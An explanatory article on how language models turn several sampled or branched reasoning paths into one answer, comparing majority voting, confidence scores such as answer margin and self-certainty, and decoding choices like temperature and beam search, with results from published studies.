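# Combining several reasoning paths or trusting the most confident one: how language models settle on an answer, and how stable it is

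## Turning several reasoning paths into one answer

A large language model answers a question by generating one small piece of text after another. Many systems choose these pieces partly at random, so the same question can get a different answer on the next attempt. Since the early 2020s, researchers have used this variation by having a model write several solutions to one question and then applying a rule to pick a single answer. One rule selects the solution in which the model's probabilities most strongly favor the answer. Another combines all the solutions, most simply by counting how many reach each answer. The rules often agree, but when they don't, the choice of rule affects whether the user gets the right answer and whether asking again gives the same one.

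### How a model writes out an answer

A language model writes text in tokens, which can be short words, parts of longer words, digits or punctuation marks. At each step the model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If only three tokens existed, with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

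A separate procedure, decoding, chooses the next token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so it gives one text per question. Sampling draws the token at random according to the probabilities. In the example above, the second token would come up about one time in four.

A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. The procedure divides every logit by the temperature before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of the most likely of the three tokens rises to about 0.87; at a temperature of 2, it falls to about 0.51 and the other two become more likely. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding, so researchers often write greedy decoding as "temperature 0". In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues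 (2021) used temperature 0 when a model had one guess at a problem and 0.7 when it had a hundred.

Most of the work on combining answers concerns questions that take several steps. Models do much better on these when they write out the steps before the answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. Each written step becomes part of the text from which the model computes its next token, so later steps can build on earlier results. For example, Cobbe and colleagues found that a model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of school word problems when trained to write out the solution first, compared with 5.2% when trained to give only the final answer. Early studies got models to write out the steps by placing worked examples before the question. Developers now train many models to reason at length without worked examples in the prompt.

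A reasoning path is one complete output, including its written steps and final answer. A drawback of writing out the steps is that an early mistake becomes part of the text that everything later depends on. Cobbe and colleagues observed that the models of 2021 rarely recovered once a solution had gone wrong.

### One question, two answers

In an invented word problem, a baker fills 6 trays with 8 rolls each. She sells half of the rolls in the morning and 10 more in the afternoon. How many rolls remain?

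One path might run: "6 × 8 = 48 rolls. Half of 48 is 24, so 24 remain at noon. 24 − 10 = 14. The answer is 14." Another might run: "6 × 8 = 48 rolls. 48 − 10 = 38, and half of 38 is 19. The answer is 19." Both paths begin the same way and calculate correctly, but they diverge at the token after "48 rolls." There, the second path takes the sales in the wrong order, which leads to a wrong answer.

The same thing happens with real models. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) includes a question about the distance between two stops on a 60-mile bike trip, one after 20 miles and the other 15 miles before the end. With greedy decoding, PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, left out the last 15 miles and answered 40. Two sampled paths gave the correct answer, 25. One subtracted both stretches from 60, while the other found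 the second stop's position and subtracted the first's.

The task is to return one answer from *k* reasoning paths for the same question. In published experiments, *k* is often 10 or 40. The rule for choosing the answer uses only the paths and the probabilities the model computed while writing them. There is no answer key and, in the methods discussed here, no second model trained to grade the solutions.

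The most-confident-path rule gives each path a confidence score and returns the answer of the path with the highest score. The other paths' answers do not affect the result. Wang and Zhou (2024) proposed a rule of this kind in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*.

Pooling groups the paths by final answer, however different their steps, and returns the answer with the most support. Under a majority vote, each path counts once and the largest group wins, even if it holds fewer than half of the paths. Wang and colleagues named this rule self-consistency. Under a weighted sum, each path counts in proportion to its confidence score. Some rules mix these approaches, for example by discarding the least confident paths and taking a vote among the rest.

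### Probability, confidence and frequency

Discussions of these rules go wrong when people treat "likely", "confident" and "common" as near-synonyms, as they do in everyday speech. The invented figures below show four paths for the baker's problem.

| Path | What it does | Answer | Probability of the whole text | Confidence in the final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gives a number at once, with no steps | 38 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
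| B | Halves 48, then takes away 10 | 14 | 0.0003 | 0.80 |
| C | Takes the same steps in other words | 14 | 0.0001 | 0.75 |
| D | Takes away 10, then halves | 19 | 0.0002 | 0.95 |

The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. Path A scores far higher on this measure, mainly because it is short. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a product of about 0.35, and a hundred give about 0.00003. A careful solution therefore looks improbable next to a number given without any working, so researchers often average over the tokens to correct for length. The average still reflects every word of the path, including choices of phrasing that don't affect the arithmetic.

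Confidence in the final answer depends only on the probabilities of the few tokens that spell out the answer. A common measure is the difference in probability between the most likely token and the second most likely at that point. Path A scores badly because, without any intermediate steps, the model gives several numbers nearly the same probability. Path D scores best even though its answer is wrong. Its mistake comes earlier, and after "half of 38 is", 19 is almost the only possible continuation. A high score means that the answer follows firmly from the text before it, even if that text is wrong.

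An answer's frequency can only be measured across the set of paths. Here 14 is the most common answer, reached by two of the four paths. An answer can be common even if each text leading to it is improbable, because many different texts may lead to it.

On these figures, the most probable text gives 38, the most confident path gives 19 and the vote gives 14, which is correct. In a published example from Wang and Zhou's paper, the most confident path is right and a majority vote is wrong. A shopper buys 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of that price. The paper shows five paths from PaLM-2 Large, a later Google model. Four give $60, all with a confidence below 0.06, while the fifth works through the discount and reaches the correct answer of $64 with a confidence of 0.994.

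### What it means for an answer to be stable

A rule is stable on a question if it returns the same answer every time it is run. Sampling produces new paths on each run, so a vote that the answer 14 won by six paths to four may go the other way next time. Greedy decoding involves no random draw, but rules that build on it can still be unstable. If two paths with different answers score 0.95 and 0.94, a tiny shift in the logits, which a change of hardware or software can cause, is enough to change which one wins. Wang and Zhou gave this sensitivity as their reason for adding up confidence over all paths that share an answer rather than relying on the single best path.

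Stability is different from accuracy. A rule that answered 38 to the baker's problem every time would be perfectly stable and always wrong. A steady score doesn't guarantee stable answers either, because two runs over the same test can both score 80% and still miss different questions. Detecting this requires comparing the runs question by question, for example by measuring how often their answers differ.

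### The tests

Nearly all the evidence about these rules comes from a few public tests with fixed answers. GSM8K, which Cobbe and colleagues introduced, has about 8,500 school word problems much like the baker's, with about 1,000 set aside for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. MultiArith is an older, smaller set of word problems that also need more than one step.

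In the year parity task, a model has to recall the year a named celebrity was born and then classify it as even or odd. Wang and Zhou used 100 names. Models that answer directly do little better than chance.

StrategyQA, from *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (Geva, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021), is a set of 2,780 yes-or-no questions that do not spell out the steps needed to answer them. For example, answering the question in the paper's title requires knowing when Aristotle lived and when the laptop was invented, but the question mentions neither date. *CommonsenseQA* (Talmor, Herzig and colleagues, 2018) tests everyday knowledge with 12,247 multiple-choice questions written by crowd workers.

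The harder tests come from competitions and specialists. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a high-school contest with 30 problems a year across two exams. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, points out that a program can therefore grade answers by exact match. HMMT, the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, is about the same size, with 33 problems in the 2026 version in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026). On tests this small, a single problem is worth about three percentage points, which matters when two rules have similar scores.

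GPQA contains graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, with four options each. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), skilled people from outside the field scored 34% after more than half an hour with web access, while experts in the field scored 65%. Researchers mostly use its hardest 198 questions, known as GPQA Diamond.

GSM8K no longer separates the leading models. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, reported that frontier models score about 95% on it and found errors in about 5% of its questions, though they also showed that some of the remaining failures were real mistakes by the models. *RIMO* (2025), which presents a harder mathematics test, also calls GSM8K largely saturated. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, define saturation as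 the point where a test can no longer reliably tell the top models apart, and found high or very high levels of it in 29 of 60 tests.

Models now score high on the harder tests too. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 95.0% on AIME and 88.3% on HMMT in 2025, while the top 1% of human entrants scored 84.4% and 66.8%. Vals AI, a testing company, has stopped running GPQA Diamond on new models. The two best scores on its *GPQA Diamond* page (2026), 95.45% and 95.20%, differ by about half a question.

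A saturated test is also poorly suited to comparing answering rules. If all ten paths for a question end in the same answer, every rule returns that answer, and a model that is right 95% of the time leaves few questions on which the rules could differ. Results from older models are therefore still useful. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, PaLM-540B with greedy decoding solved 56.5% of GSM8K, which left nearly half of the test for a better rule to improve on. Such results show how the rules behave when paths disagree, but they are a poor guide to how many points a rule would add to a 2026 model on the same questions.

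Reasoning paths still disagree in newer models, but on harder questions than before. The research group Epoch AI found that GPT-5 was right in 69% of its attempts at four of the more difficult AIME problems, the best score of any model at the time. Yet it solved each problem at least once in four tries, so there was always a correct path to choose.

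## Drawing paths that differ from one another

A system that pools answers first needs reasoning paths that differ, and above all paths that contain different mistakes. Whatever rule it uses to choose an answer, it can't return one that none of the paths reached, and it gains nothing from ten copies of the same path, which is what ten runs of greedy decoding produce.

Suppose a model reaches the right answer on 30% of its paths. If the other 70% are spread over ten wrong answers at 7% each, a vote over enough paths will almost always return the right answer. If 40% of the paths reach the same wrong answer, the vote returns that answer, and drawing more paths makes this more certain. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that voting can succeed even when most single paths are wrong, provided the wrong answers are diverse.

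*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) measures this scatter with a collision index, the probability that two wrong paths for the same question give the same wrong answer. If n paths are wrong and n_a of them give the wrong answer a, the index is the sum of n_a(n_a − 1) over all wrong answers, divided by n(n − 1). If four wrong paths for the baker's problem end in 19, 19, 38 and 10, the index is 2/12, or about 0.17. If all four end in 19, the index is 1.

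### Sampling with a limit on unlikely tokens

The usual way to get different paths is to sample at a temperature above zero. A higher temperature makes the paths diverge sooner, but it also makes poor tokens more likely. A vocabulary holds tens of thousands of tokens, most of them nonsense at any point in a path. Even if the nonsense tokens together have only a 1% probability at each step, a path of 200 tokens has an 87% chance of containing at least one.

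Most samplers therefore drop the unlikely tokens before the draw and rescale the rest to add up to one. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With three tokens at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, top-k with k = 2 and top-p with p = 0.9 both keep the first two, which become about 0.74 and 0.26. The methods differ when the model is nearly certain. If the first token has a probability of 0.95, top-p keeps only that token, while top-k still keeps two. A newer variant, min-p, keeps every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's.

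Samplers often combine these settings. *DoubtLess* (2026), a paper on making reasoning models more efficient, lists the recommended values for the reasoning mode of Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models, as a temperature of 0.6, a k of 20 and a p of 0.95. Wang and colleagues used temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7 and mostly kept the top 40 tokens. Their vote gave similar results on GSM8K across a range of such settings.

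Sampling tends to repeat common continuations and miss rare ones, and no setting fully prevents this. Because each draw is independent, a continuation with probability q appears at least once in k draws with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. A continuation with a probability of 1% therefore has only about a 10% chance of appearing among ten paths.

### Beam search

Beam search looks for texts that are probable as a whole. It maintains a fixed number of partial texts, called beams, extends each with every possible next token, and keeps only the most probable results. The final beams often differ by only a few words.

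Wang and colleagues compared beam search with sampling on UL2-20B, an open Google model with 20 billion parameters. They used MultiArith and AQuA, a set of algebra problems with five answer options. The table shows accuracy in percent for one, five and ten beams or paths.

| Method | AQuA: 1 | 5 | 10 | MultiArith: 1 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable beam | 23.6 | 19.3 | 16.1 | 10.7 | 12.0 | 11.3 |
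| Vote over the beams | 23.6 | 19.8 | 21.2 | 10.7 | 11.8 | 11.4 |
| Vote over sampled paths | 19.7 | 24.9 | 25.3 | 9.5 | 11.3 | 12.3 |

On AQuA, accuracy fell with a wider search for the most probable text and rose with more sampled paths. The experiment is weak evidence, though, because guessing would score 20% on AQuA, the sampled results varied by around two points between runs, and the three methods stayed within about a point of each other on MultiArith at ten paths. The gap widened with more sampling, and at forty paths the vote reached 26.9% on AQuA and 15.0% on MultiArith.

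A later comparison on a small model gave a similar result. In *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on GSM8K. Going from two beams to eight raised beam search's accuracy only from 35.1% to 36.9%. Voting over paths sampled at a temperature of 0.6 raised accuracy from 29.6% with two paths to 41.3% with eight.

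### Branching at the first token

Wang and Zhou varied only the first token. Their method takes the ten most probable first tokens, starts one path from each and continues every path greedily. They gave the models nothing but the question in a plain question-and-answer format, without worked examples or an instruction to reason. The branched paths competed on answer margin, the gap between the two likeliest tokens in the final answer. On GSM8K the results were:

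| Method | Mistral-7B | PaLM-2 Large |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 9.9% | 34.8% |
| Ten sampled paths, majority vote | 12.9% | 40.6% |
| Ten branched paths, highest answer margin | 25.1% | 63.2% |

When Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, generated a single answer, sampling and beam search both did worse than greedy decoding. Sampling scored 4.9% to 7.5%, depending on the variant, and beam search with ten beams scored 6.7%.

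Wang and Zhou attribute the gap to the first token. Without a prompt to reason, these models tend strongly to answer at once, so most sampled paths open with the answer and contain no reasoning. In the problem about the 16 glasses, the path that reached $64 began with the tenth most probable first token. Branching always tries that token, which sampling would rarely have drawn.

This also explains the effect of k, the number of first tokens tried. Accuracy generally rose with k because worked solutions often began with low-ranked tokens. The effect was smaller for models with instruction tuning, a further round of training that includes many worked solutions, because their top few first tokens usually led to written steps. Branching still helped these models, raising the accuracy of the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B from 31.2% to 38.2% on GSM8K and from 37.8% to 66.5% on MultiArith.

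Branching can only find solutions the model is able to write. In one task, the model has to track a coin that several people may or may not flip. Branching raised PaLM-2 Large's accuracy from 70% to 94% with two people, but only from 48% to 55% with four. Wang and Zhou found that correct paths appeared mostly when a solution needed one or two steps, and were rare when it needed three or more.

Changing a later token usually helps less. A path that opens with "5" has already given an answer, and few continuations change it. But the best place to branch depends on the wording. In the year parity task, branching in mid-sentence also worked, because a text that starts "Nicolas Cage was born in" can still continue with "1964" instead of "an odd year".

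### Spreading the first tokens and stepping back once

Starting paths from the top ten first tokens in order can waste much of the computation. In *GCoT-Decoding*, Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) examined 100 GSM8K questions on which the path from the top-ranked token was wrong, and found that the top few tokens tended to lead to nearly the same mistake. The path from the second-ranked token was right on 8% of these questions and the path from the third on 2%, compared with 23% for the fifth and 44% for the tenth.

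One method picks first tokens at ranks that follow the Fibonacci sequence (1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on), so the tenth path starts from the token ranked 89th. Each path continues greedily, and the method checks the probability of every token from the third onward. At the first dip, a token whose probability is below 0.2 and lower than that of both its neighbors, the method goes back to the token before the dip and branches over the two most probable options at that position. One of these is the token already there, so branching adds one new path.

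In one example, the question is what position the American football player Von Miller plays. One path begins "Von Miller plays", where "plays" has a probability of only 0.09, and ends with the wrong answer, defensive end. The method goes back and replaces "Miller", which gives the correct answer, "Von plays the outside linebacker position". Branching after "plays" still led to the wrong answer.

Luo and colleagues then removed or replaced one part of the method at a time. Replacing Fibonacci ranks with consecutive ranks lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 21.8% to 17.5% for Gemma-7B, an open Google model, and from 18.0% to 13.1% for Mistral-7B. Removing the step back had a smaller effect, lowering the scores to 20.8% and 16.5%. Accuracy leveled off after about five paths, when the Fibonacci ranks have reached the eighth-ranked token.

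On SQuAD, a reading test with answers taken from a passage, the step back occurred on 28% of questions and corrected a wrong greedy answer in 36.5% of those cases. These corrections covered about 10% of all questions, but the overall score rose only 1.9 points, from 52.7 to 54.6. Either the pooled answer must often have been right already, or the extra branches must have made other answers wrong. Stepping back at a random or late position lowered the score slightly.

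Wang and Zhou's earlier comparison of branching and sampling changed two things at once, since they chose among branched paths by answer margin and among sampled paths by vote. Luo and colleagues kept their own rule for pooling answers and changed only how they drew the ten paths. Gemma-7B scored 21.8% on GSM8K with branching and between 7.9% and 9.4% with sampling, so the paths themselves account for much of the earlier gap. The exact size of their effect is less certain, because an ordinary vote over ten sampled paths scored 17.2% for the same model elsewhere in Luo and colleagues' paper.

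### Exploring the tree without random draws

All possible outputs for a question form a tree that splits wherever more than one next token is available. Dropping unlikely tokens prunes this tree, leaving only one branch where the model is nearly certain. Sampling chooses among the remaining branches at random and often repeats parts of earlier paths. Li and colleagues found that, in code generation, the share of tokens that repeated the opening of an earlier path rose from about 11% to about 17% as the number of paths grew.

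An alternative, Distinct Leaf Enumeration, follows a different path each time. It first generates the greedy path and records every alternative token that survives pruning. It then picks the alternative whose path, up to and including that token, has the highest probability, and completes that path greedily, which may add more alternatives. In a worked example, the greedy path leaves three open branches with probabilities of 0.10, 0.27 and 0.186, so the search follows the 0.27 branch next. The search ends after k paths or when no branches remain.

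Two paths can differ at one token and then continue with the same words. If ten tokens in a row match an earlier branch from the same point, the procedure stops generating the new branch and uses the computation elsewhere. When Li and colleagues let such branches continue, more than 85% reached the same answer as the earlier branch.

The table compares a majority vote over sampled paths with one over enumerated paths on GSM8K. Both used the same pruning (k = 10, p = 0.95).

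| Model | Sampling, 2 paths | Enumeration, 2 paths | Sampling, 8 paths | Enumeration, 8 paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.5% | 34.8% | 38.7% | 44.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.6% | 33.1% | 39.7% | 38.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 56.3% | 64.5% | 72.5% | 71.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.1% | 84.2% | 89.2% | 89.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.6% | 89.9% | 92.8% | 91.7% |

Enumeration clearly outperforms sampling when the model is small and there are only two paths. With eight paths, sampling does better on three of the five models. Even for the smallest model, part of enumeration's advantage comes from a weak baseline, since plain sampling at a temperature of 0.6 reached 41.3% with eight paths.

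Enumeration also saves computation because its paths share their openings, so a system that stores earlier computations has less new text to generate. In one comparison with 32 paths per question, sampling and enumeration both scored about 34%, but sampling needed more than 150 new tokens per path and enumeration fewer than 20.

Li and colleagues also tested early against late branching separately, by changing the order in which the branches open. With a different pruning rule and eight paths, the smallest model scored 44.4% when the earliest branches opened first and 34.1% when the latest did. With two paths, the scores were 35.4% and 33.8%, so going from two paths to eight added almost nothing when the latest branches opened first.

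### When ordinary sampling is enough

Branching is most useful when a model would otherwise answer without working through the problem, but a short instruction to reason step by step largely prevents that. In Wang and Zhou's tests on GSM8K, adding such an instruction raised the accuracy of a vote over ten sampled paths from 12.9% to 39.4% for Mistral-7B and from 40.6% to 85.3% for PaLM-2 Large. With the instruction, PaLM-2 Large scored 75.1% on a single greedy path, higher than it scored with ten branched paths and no instruction.

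Combining branching with the instruction raised accuracy further when the system added up the answer margins of all paths that reached the same answer. Accuracy was 48.4% for Mistral-7B, nine points above sampling, and 87.0% for PaLM-2 Large, less than two points above sampling. The choice between branching and sampling matters little for a capable model that already writes out its steps. Wang and colleagues had earlier found a similar benefit from sampling without branching. With PaLM-540B instructed to reason, a vote over forty paths raised accuracy on GSM8K from 43.0% to 69.2%.

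Models trained to reason write long solutions without being told to, but their mistakes are more alike. Althoubi ran two sizes of Qwen3 model with the reasoning mode on and off, which kept the weights the same. The collision index was higher with reasoning on for both models on all five tests. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51, and the number of distinct answers fell from 522 to 339.

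Voting was no less useful overall, because the models were also wrong less often. The share of questions on which fewer than half of the eight paths were correct fell from 37% to 14% on average. On MATH-500, voting over eight paths instead of using one raised scores by 1.1 points for reasoning models and 3.5 for others, in both cases about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. Althoubi did not test branching, so the case for plain sampling here is partly indirect. It relies in part on the fact that reasoning models seldom make the error that first-token branching corrects.

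### What too much randomness costs

The best temperature depends on the model and the number of paths. Du, Yang and Welleck (2025), in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, measured the accuracy of a majority vote at many temperatures. For a fixed number of paths, accuracy rose with temperature to a single, fairly flat peak and then declined. General-purpose models did best at about 0.5 to 0.7, and models with extra training on the task at about 0.9 to 1.1. The best temperature was higher with more paths, though the best range changed little beyond 32 paths.

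The decline comes from errors that build on each other. As the temperature rises, the model's uncertainty about the next token grows slowly at first and then jumps. When Du and colleagues raised the temperature but held the model to its greedy text, the uncertainty stayed low, so the jump came from the sampled text and not from the temperature alone. One bad token makes another more likely, until the path becomes incoherent. In Li and colleagues' experiments, raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 cut the smallest model's accuracy with an eight-path vote from 41.3% to 31.6%.

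The best temperature varies by question, so mixing several temperatures in one set of paths might help. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, tested this with four models, typically drawing 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. On nearly every question, the success rate had one peak and fell toward zero at high temperatures. The best possible mixture beat any fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of paths, but choosing a single temperature to suit the number of paths recovered much of that gain.

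Orly and colleagues measured coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct path, which bad paths affect less than they affect a vote. Du and colleagues' method for choosing a temperature accounts for this difference by setting the temperature 0.1 lower for a majority vote than for a system that can pick out a single good path.

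## Scoring each path and returning the most confident one

The most-confident-path rule is only as good as the score it uses to rank the paths, and researchers have tried several.

### Four scores

The raw log-probability measures how likely the model was to write the whole text of the path. Multiplying hundreds of probabilities gives inconveniently small numbers, so programs add their logarithms instead. If a path has n tokens and the model gave the t-th token a probability of p_t, then

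log-probability = log p_1 + log p_2 + … + log p_n

Each log probability is at most zero, so an extra token can never raise the total. Suppose a model can answer in two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, or write a 20-token solution in which each token has a probability of 0.9. With natural logarithms, the short answer scores −1.61 and the solution −2.11, so the short answer wins even though each of its tokens is much less probable.

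The length-normalised log-probability divides this sum by n. The short answer now scores −0.80 and the solution −0.11, which reverses the order. Raising e to the power of these averages gives a typical probability per token of 0.45 for the short answer and 0.90 for the solution. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to minus the average. Lower perplexity always means a higher average, so both measures pick the same path.

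Wang and Zhou computed the answer margin, written Δ, by averaging the gap between the two likeliest tokens over the m tokens of the final answer:

Δ = (1/m) × the sum over answer tokens of (highest probability − second-highest probability)

If the answer 14 consists of the tokens "1" and "4", and the top two probabilities are 0.90 and 0.06 for the first and 0.80 and 0.08 for the second, the margins are 0.84 and 0.72, and Δ is their average, 0.78. The margin can differ most from the top token's probability when the model is unsure. A top token at 0.5 has a margin of 0.05 if the next token is at 0.45, but a margin of 0.45 if ten other tokens have 0.05 each. For a top token at 0.95, the margin is always between 0.90 and 0.95. Wang and Zhou also tried using the top token's probability alone, which did slightly worse.

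Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, proposed a score that uses the model's probabilities for every possible token, including those it did not write. Self-certainty measures how far these probabilities are from a uniform distribution, in which all tokens are equally likely. If the vocabulary has V tokens and p_t(j) is the probability of token j at step t, then

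self-certainty = −(1/(n × V)) × the sum over all steps t and tokens j of log(V × p_t(j))

A uniform distribution scores 0. With a vocabulary of three tokens, a single step with probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 scores about 0.31, and one with 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 scores 0.93. Changing the last two values to 0.09 and 0.01 raises the score to 1.27, even though the top token is no more likely and its lead over the second token has shrunk from 0.85 to 0.81. Every token has equal weight in the sum, so the score depends heavily on how small the probabilities of the unlikely tokens are.

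### What each score needs from the model

Anyone who runs an open model can record all the numbers these formulas use, but many commercial interfaces don't return token probabilities. A majority vote needs only the text, so it works with any interface. The two log-probabilities need the probability of each token the model wrote. The answer margin needs two numbers per answer token and a way to locate the answer in the text.

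Self-certainty needs the most data because it uses the probability of every token in the vocabulary at each step. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a path of 5,000 tokens involves 500 million probabilities. The model computes them anyway, so calculating the score as the path is written adds almost no work, but storing them or sending them to a user is impractical. Later studies therefore often use a shortened version that averages −log p over the 20 most likely tokens at each step. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) and *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Liu, Liu and Ran, 2026) both use this version.

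### Comparing the scores on ten paths

Wang and Zhou compared three of these scores on the same sets of paths. They used the first 100 questions in GSM8K and the questions in the year parity task. For each question, PaLM-2 Large generated ten paths by branching at the first token, with no instruction to reason.

| Path returned | GSM8K (100 questions) | Year parity |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy path | 44% | 57% |
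| Highest log-probability | 37% | 55% |
| Highest length-normalised log-probability | 51% | 57% |
| Highest answer margin | 72% | 95% |

With only 100 questions, the differences among the first three rows could be due to chance. The answer margin's lead is too large for that, and it also holds on the full GSM8K test, where choosing by margin beat greedy decoding by 28 points, the same gap as here. On year parity, neither log-probability did much better than guessing, which would score about 50%.

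The paths for the actor Nicolas Cage show where the advantage comes from. "Nicolas Cage was born in an odd year" had a margin of 0.117, and the one-word answers "Even" and "Odd" had margins of 0.207 and 0.198, while "1964, an even year" had a margin of 0.949. The model gave the two words similar probabilities unless it had already written the year, in which case it gave "even" a probability close to 1.

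A high margin is therefore partly a sign that the model worked through the question. When Wang and Zhou read the highest-margin paths for the 100 GSM8K questions, 88 contained written reasoning. Only 72 of the answers were correct, so at least 16 of the paths with reasoning ended in a wrong answer. Choosing the highest-margin path usually found one with reasoning, but the experiment provides much less evidence about whether it favors sound reasoning.

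Results with an instruction to reason step by step help separate the two. With the instruction, choosing the highest-margin path out of ten raised PaLM-2 Large's accuracy on GSM8K by only 3.5 points over greedy decoding, to 78.6%. Without it, the gain was 28 points. Mistral-7B's accuracy, however, still rose from 17.5% to 40.2% with the instruction. The smaller model may have continued to skip the reasoning on many greedy paths, or choosing by margin may have avoided more of its mistakes.

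### Taking the most probable sample

An older method, sample-and-rank, draws several paths at random and returns the one with the highest log-probability. In 2022, Wang and colleagues compared it with a majority vote over the same number of paths, using code-davinci-001, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained on code. Ranking improved accuracy as the number of paths grew, but much less than voting did. A vote over 40 paths raised the same model's accuracy from 14.6% to 23.4% on GSM8K and from 59.5% to 82.7% on MultiArith.

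One explanation is that PaLM-540B gave its different paths for a question nearly the same probability, whether or not the answer was right. Wang and colleagues found this after normalising the probabilities for length. A ranking of such paths depends on tiny differences, many of which come from wording.

Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, studied this with newer models, mainly from the Qwen and Olmo families, on six tests. Across different questions, more probable responses were often more likely to be correct, most clearly on MATH500. But to choose among paths, a system needs a score that separates correct from incorrect responses to the same question. Zenn and Geiping sampled 32 responses to each question at a low temperature and correlated their log-probability with correctness. On every test except MATH500, the correlations were spread evenly around zero, so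 the more probable response was about as often worse as better. On MATH500, they were positive on average.

The correlation also tended to be higher on questions that the model usually got right. This makes the correlation less useful, because almost any path leads to the right answer on those questions. Most of these results come from models with their reasoning mode turned off.

Other scores give better results. Kang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, write up to 64 solutions per question on LiveBench-Math, a test released after the model. Accuracy stopped improving at around 16 solutions when they chose by perplexity, but kept improving up to 64 when they chose by self-certainty. On the MATH test, from which MATH500 is drawn, the most self-certain of 64 solutions was right 56.7% of the time, which was better than a single sampled solution (49.1%) but worse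 than a majority vote.

### How a single path goes wrong

A longer solution has more chances for a mistake. If each step is right 98% of the time and a wrong step always ruins the answer, a solution of five steps succeeds 90% of the time and one of 30 steps only 55%. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) measured this decline with artificial school problems in which a program can check every step. The model gave a correct answer with a fully valid solution on 98.3% of problems with 15 operations, 77.0% of those with 20 and 39.7% of those with 23. But a wrong step didn't always lead to a wrong answer. At 23 operations, 31.6% of the correct answers came with an invalid solution.

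A single arithmetic error may barely affect a path's score. In a GSM8K problem that Wang and Zhou used as an example, a woman has 16 eggs, eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. One path set up the correct calculation, (16 − 3 − 4) × 2, but gave the result as $20 instead of $18. Its answer margin was 0.561, only slightly below the 0.584 of a path that correctly reached $18.

The answer margin can miss an earlier mistake, as in the baker's problem, where one path reaches 19 with high confidence. A score that covers the whole path is more likely to catch it. Kang and colleagues show two solutions to a quadratic equation, one correct and one with a mistake only in the first step. Self-certainty was lower in the later steps of the flawed solution than in those of the correct one, while perplexity was about the same in both. This is a single example, and Kang and colleagues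 warn that some paths have misleadingly high self-certainty.

Repetition can also inflate a score, since text that has already appeared is easy to predict. Kang and colleagues found that perplexity favored responses that never reached an answer, often because the model had started repeating itself. According to *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), repeated errors can be easy to predict from the surrounding text, which makes them look confident.

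Dividing the log-probability by the length doesn't always stop a direct answer from scoring highest, because a path with reasoning isn't always longer. "1964, an even year" includes the reasoning step, the birth year, but is shorter than "Nicolas Cage was born in an odd year". This may explain why normalising for length improved the result on GSM8K but hardly changed it on year parity.

Finally, a program may compute the answer margin from the wrong tokens. Programs commonly take the last number in the text as the answer to a math problem. If a path for the baker's problem ended with "14 rolls remain, so she sold 34", this method would return 34 and compute the margin from its tokens. Wang and Zhou give an example in which Mistral-7B adds up apples: "I have 3 apples, my dad has 2 more apples than me". One path repeated the question, so its last number was 2, and it had a margin of 0.722.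 Only two paths with written reasoning had higher margins, at 0.956 and 0.931. The direct answers, which were also wrong, had margins of 0.227 and 0.317.

Wang and Zhou dealt with this partly by discarding paths that end in a question mark. For the PaLM-2 models, they instead located the answer by adding "So the answer is" to the end of each path, letting the model continue, and looking for the continuation in the original text. On math problems, they dropped the path if the continuation wasn't there. On yes-or-no questions, they compared the total probability of "yes" and "true" with that of "no" and "false", because the model sometimes continued with a phrase like "We don't know" and was highly confident in it.

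### Confidence in models trained to reason

Models trained to reason almost always write out their steps, so a score now has to distinguish correct reasoning from incorrect reasoning rather than just find the paths that contain reasoning. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct path scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every correct path scores higher than every wrong one.

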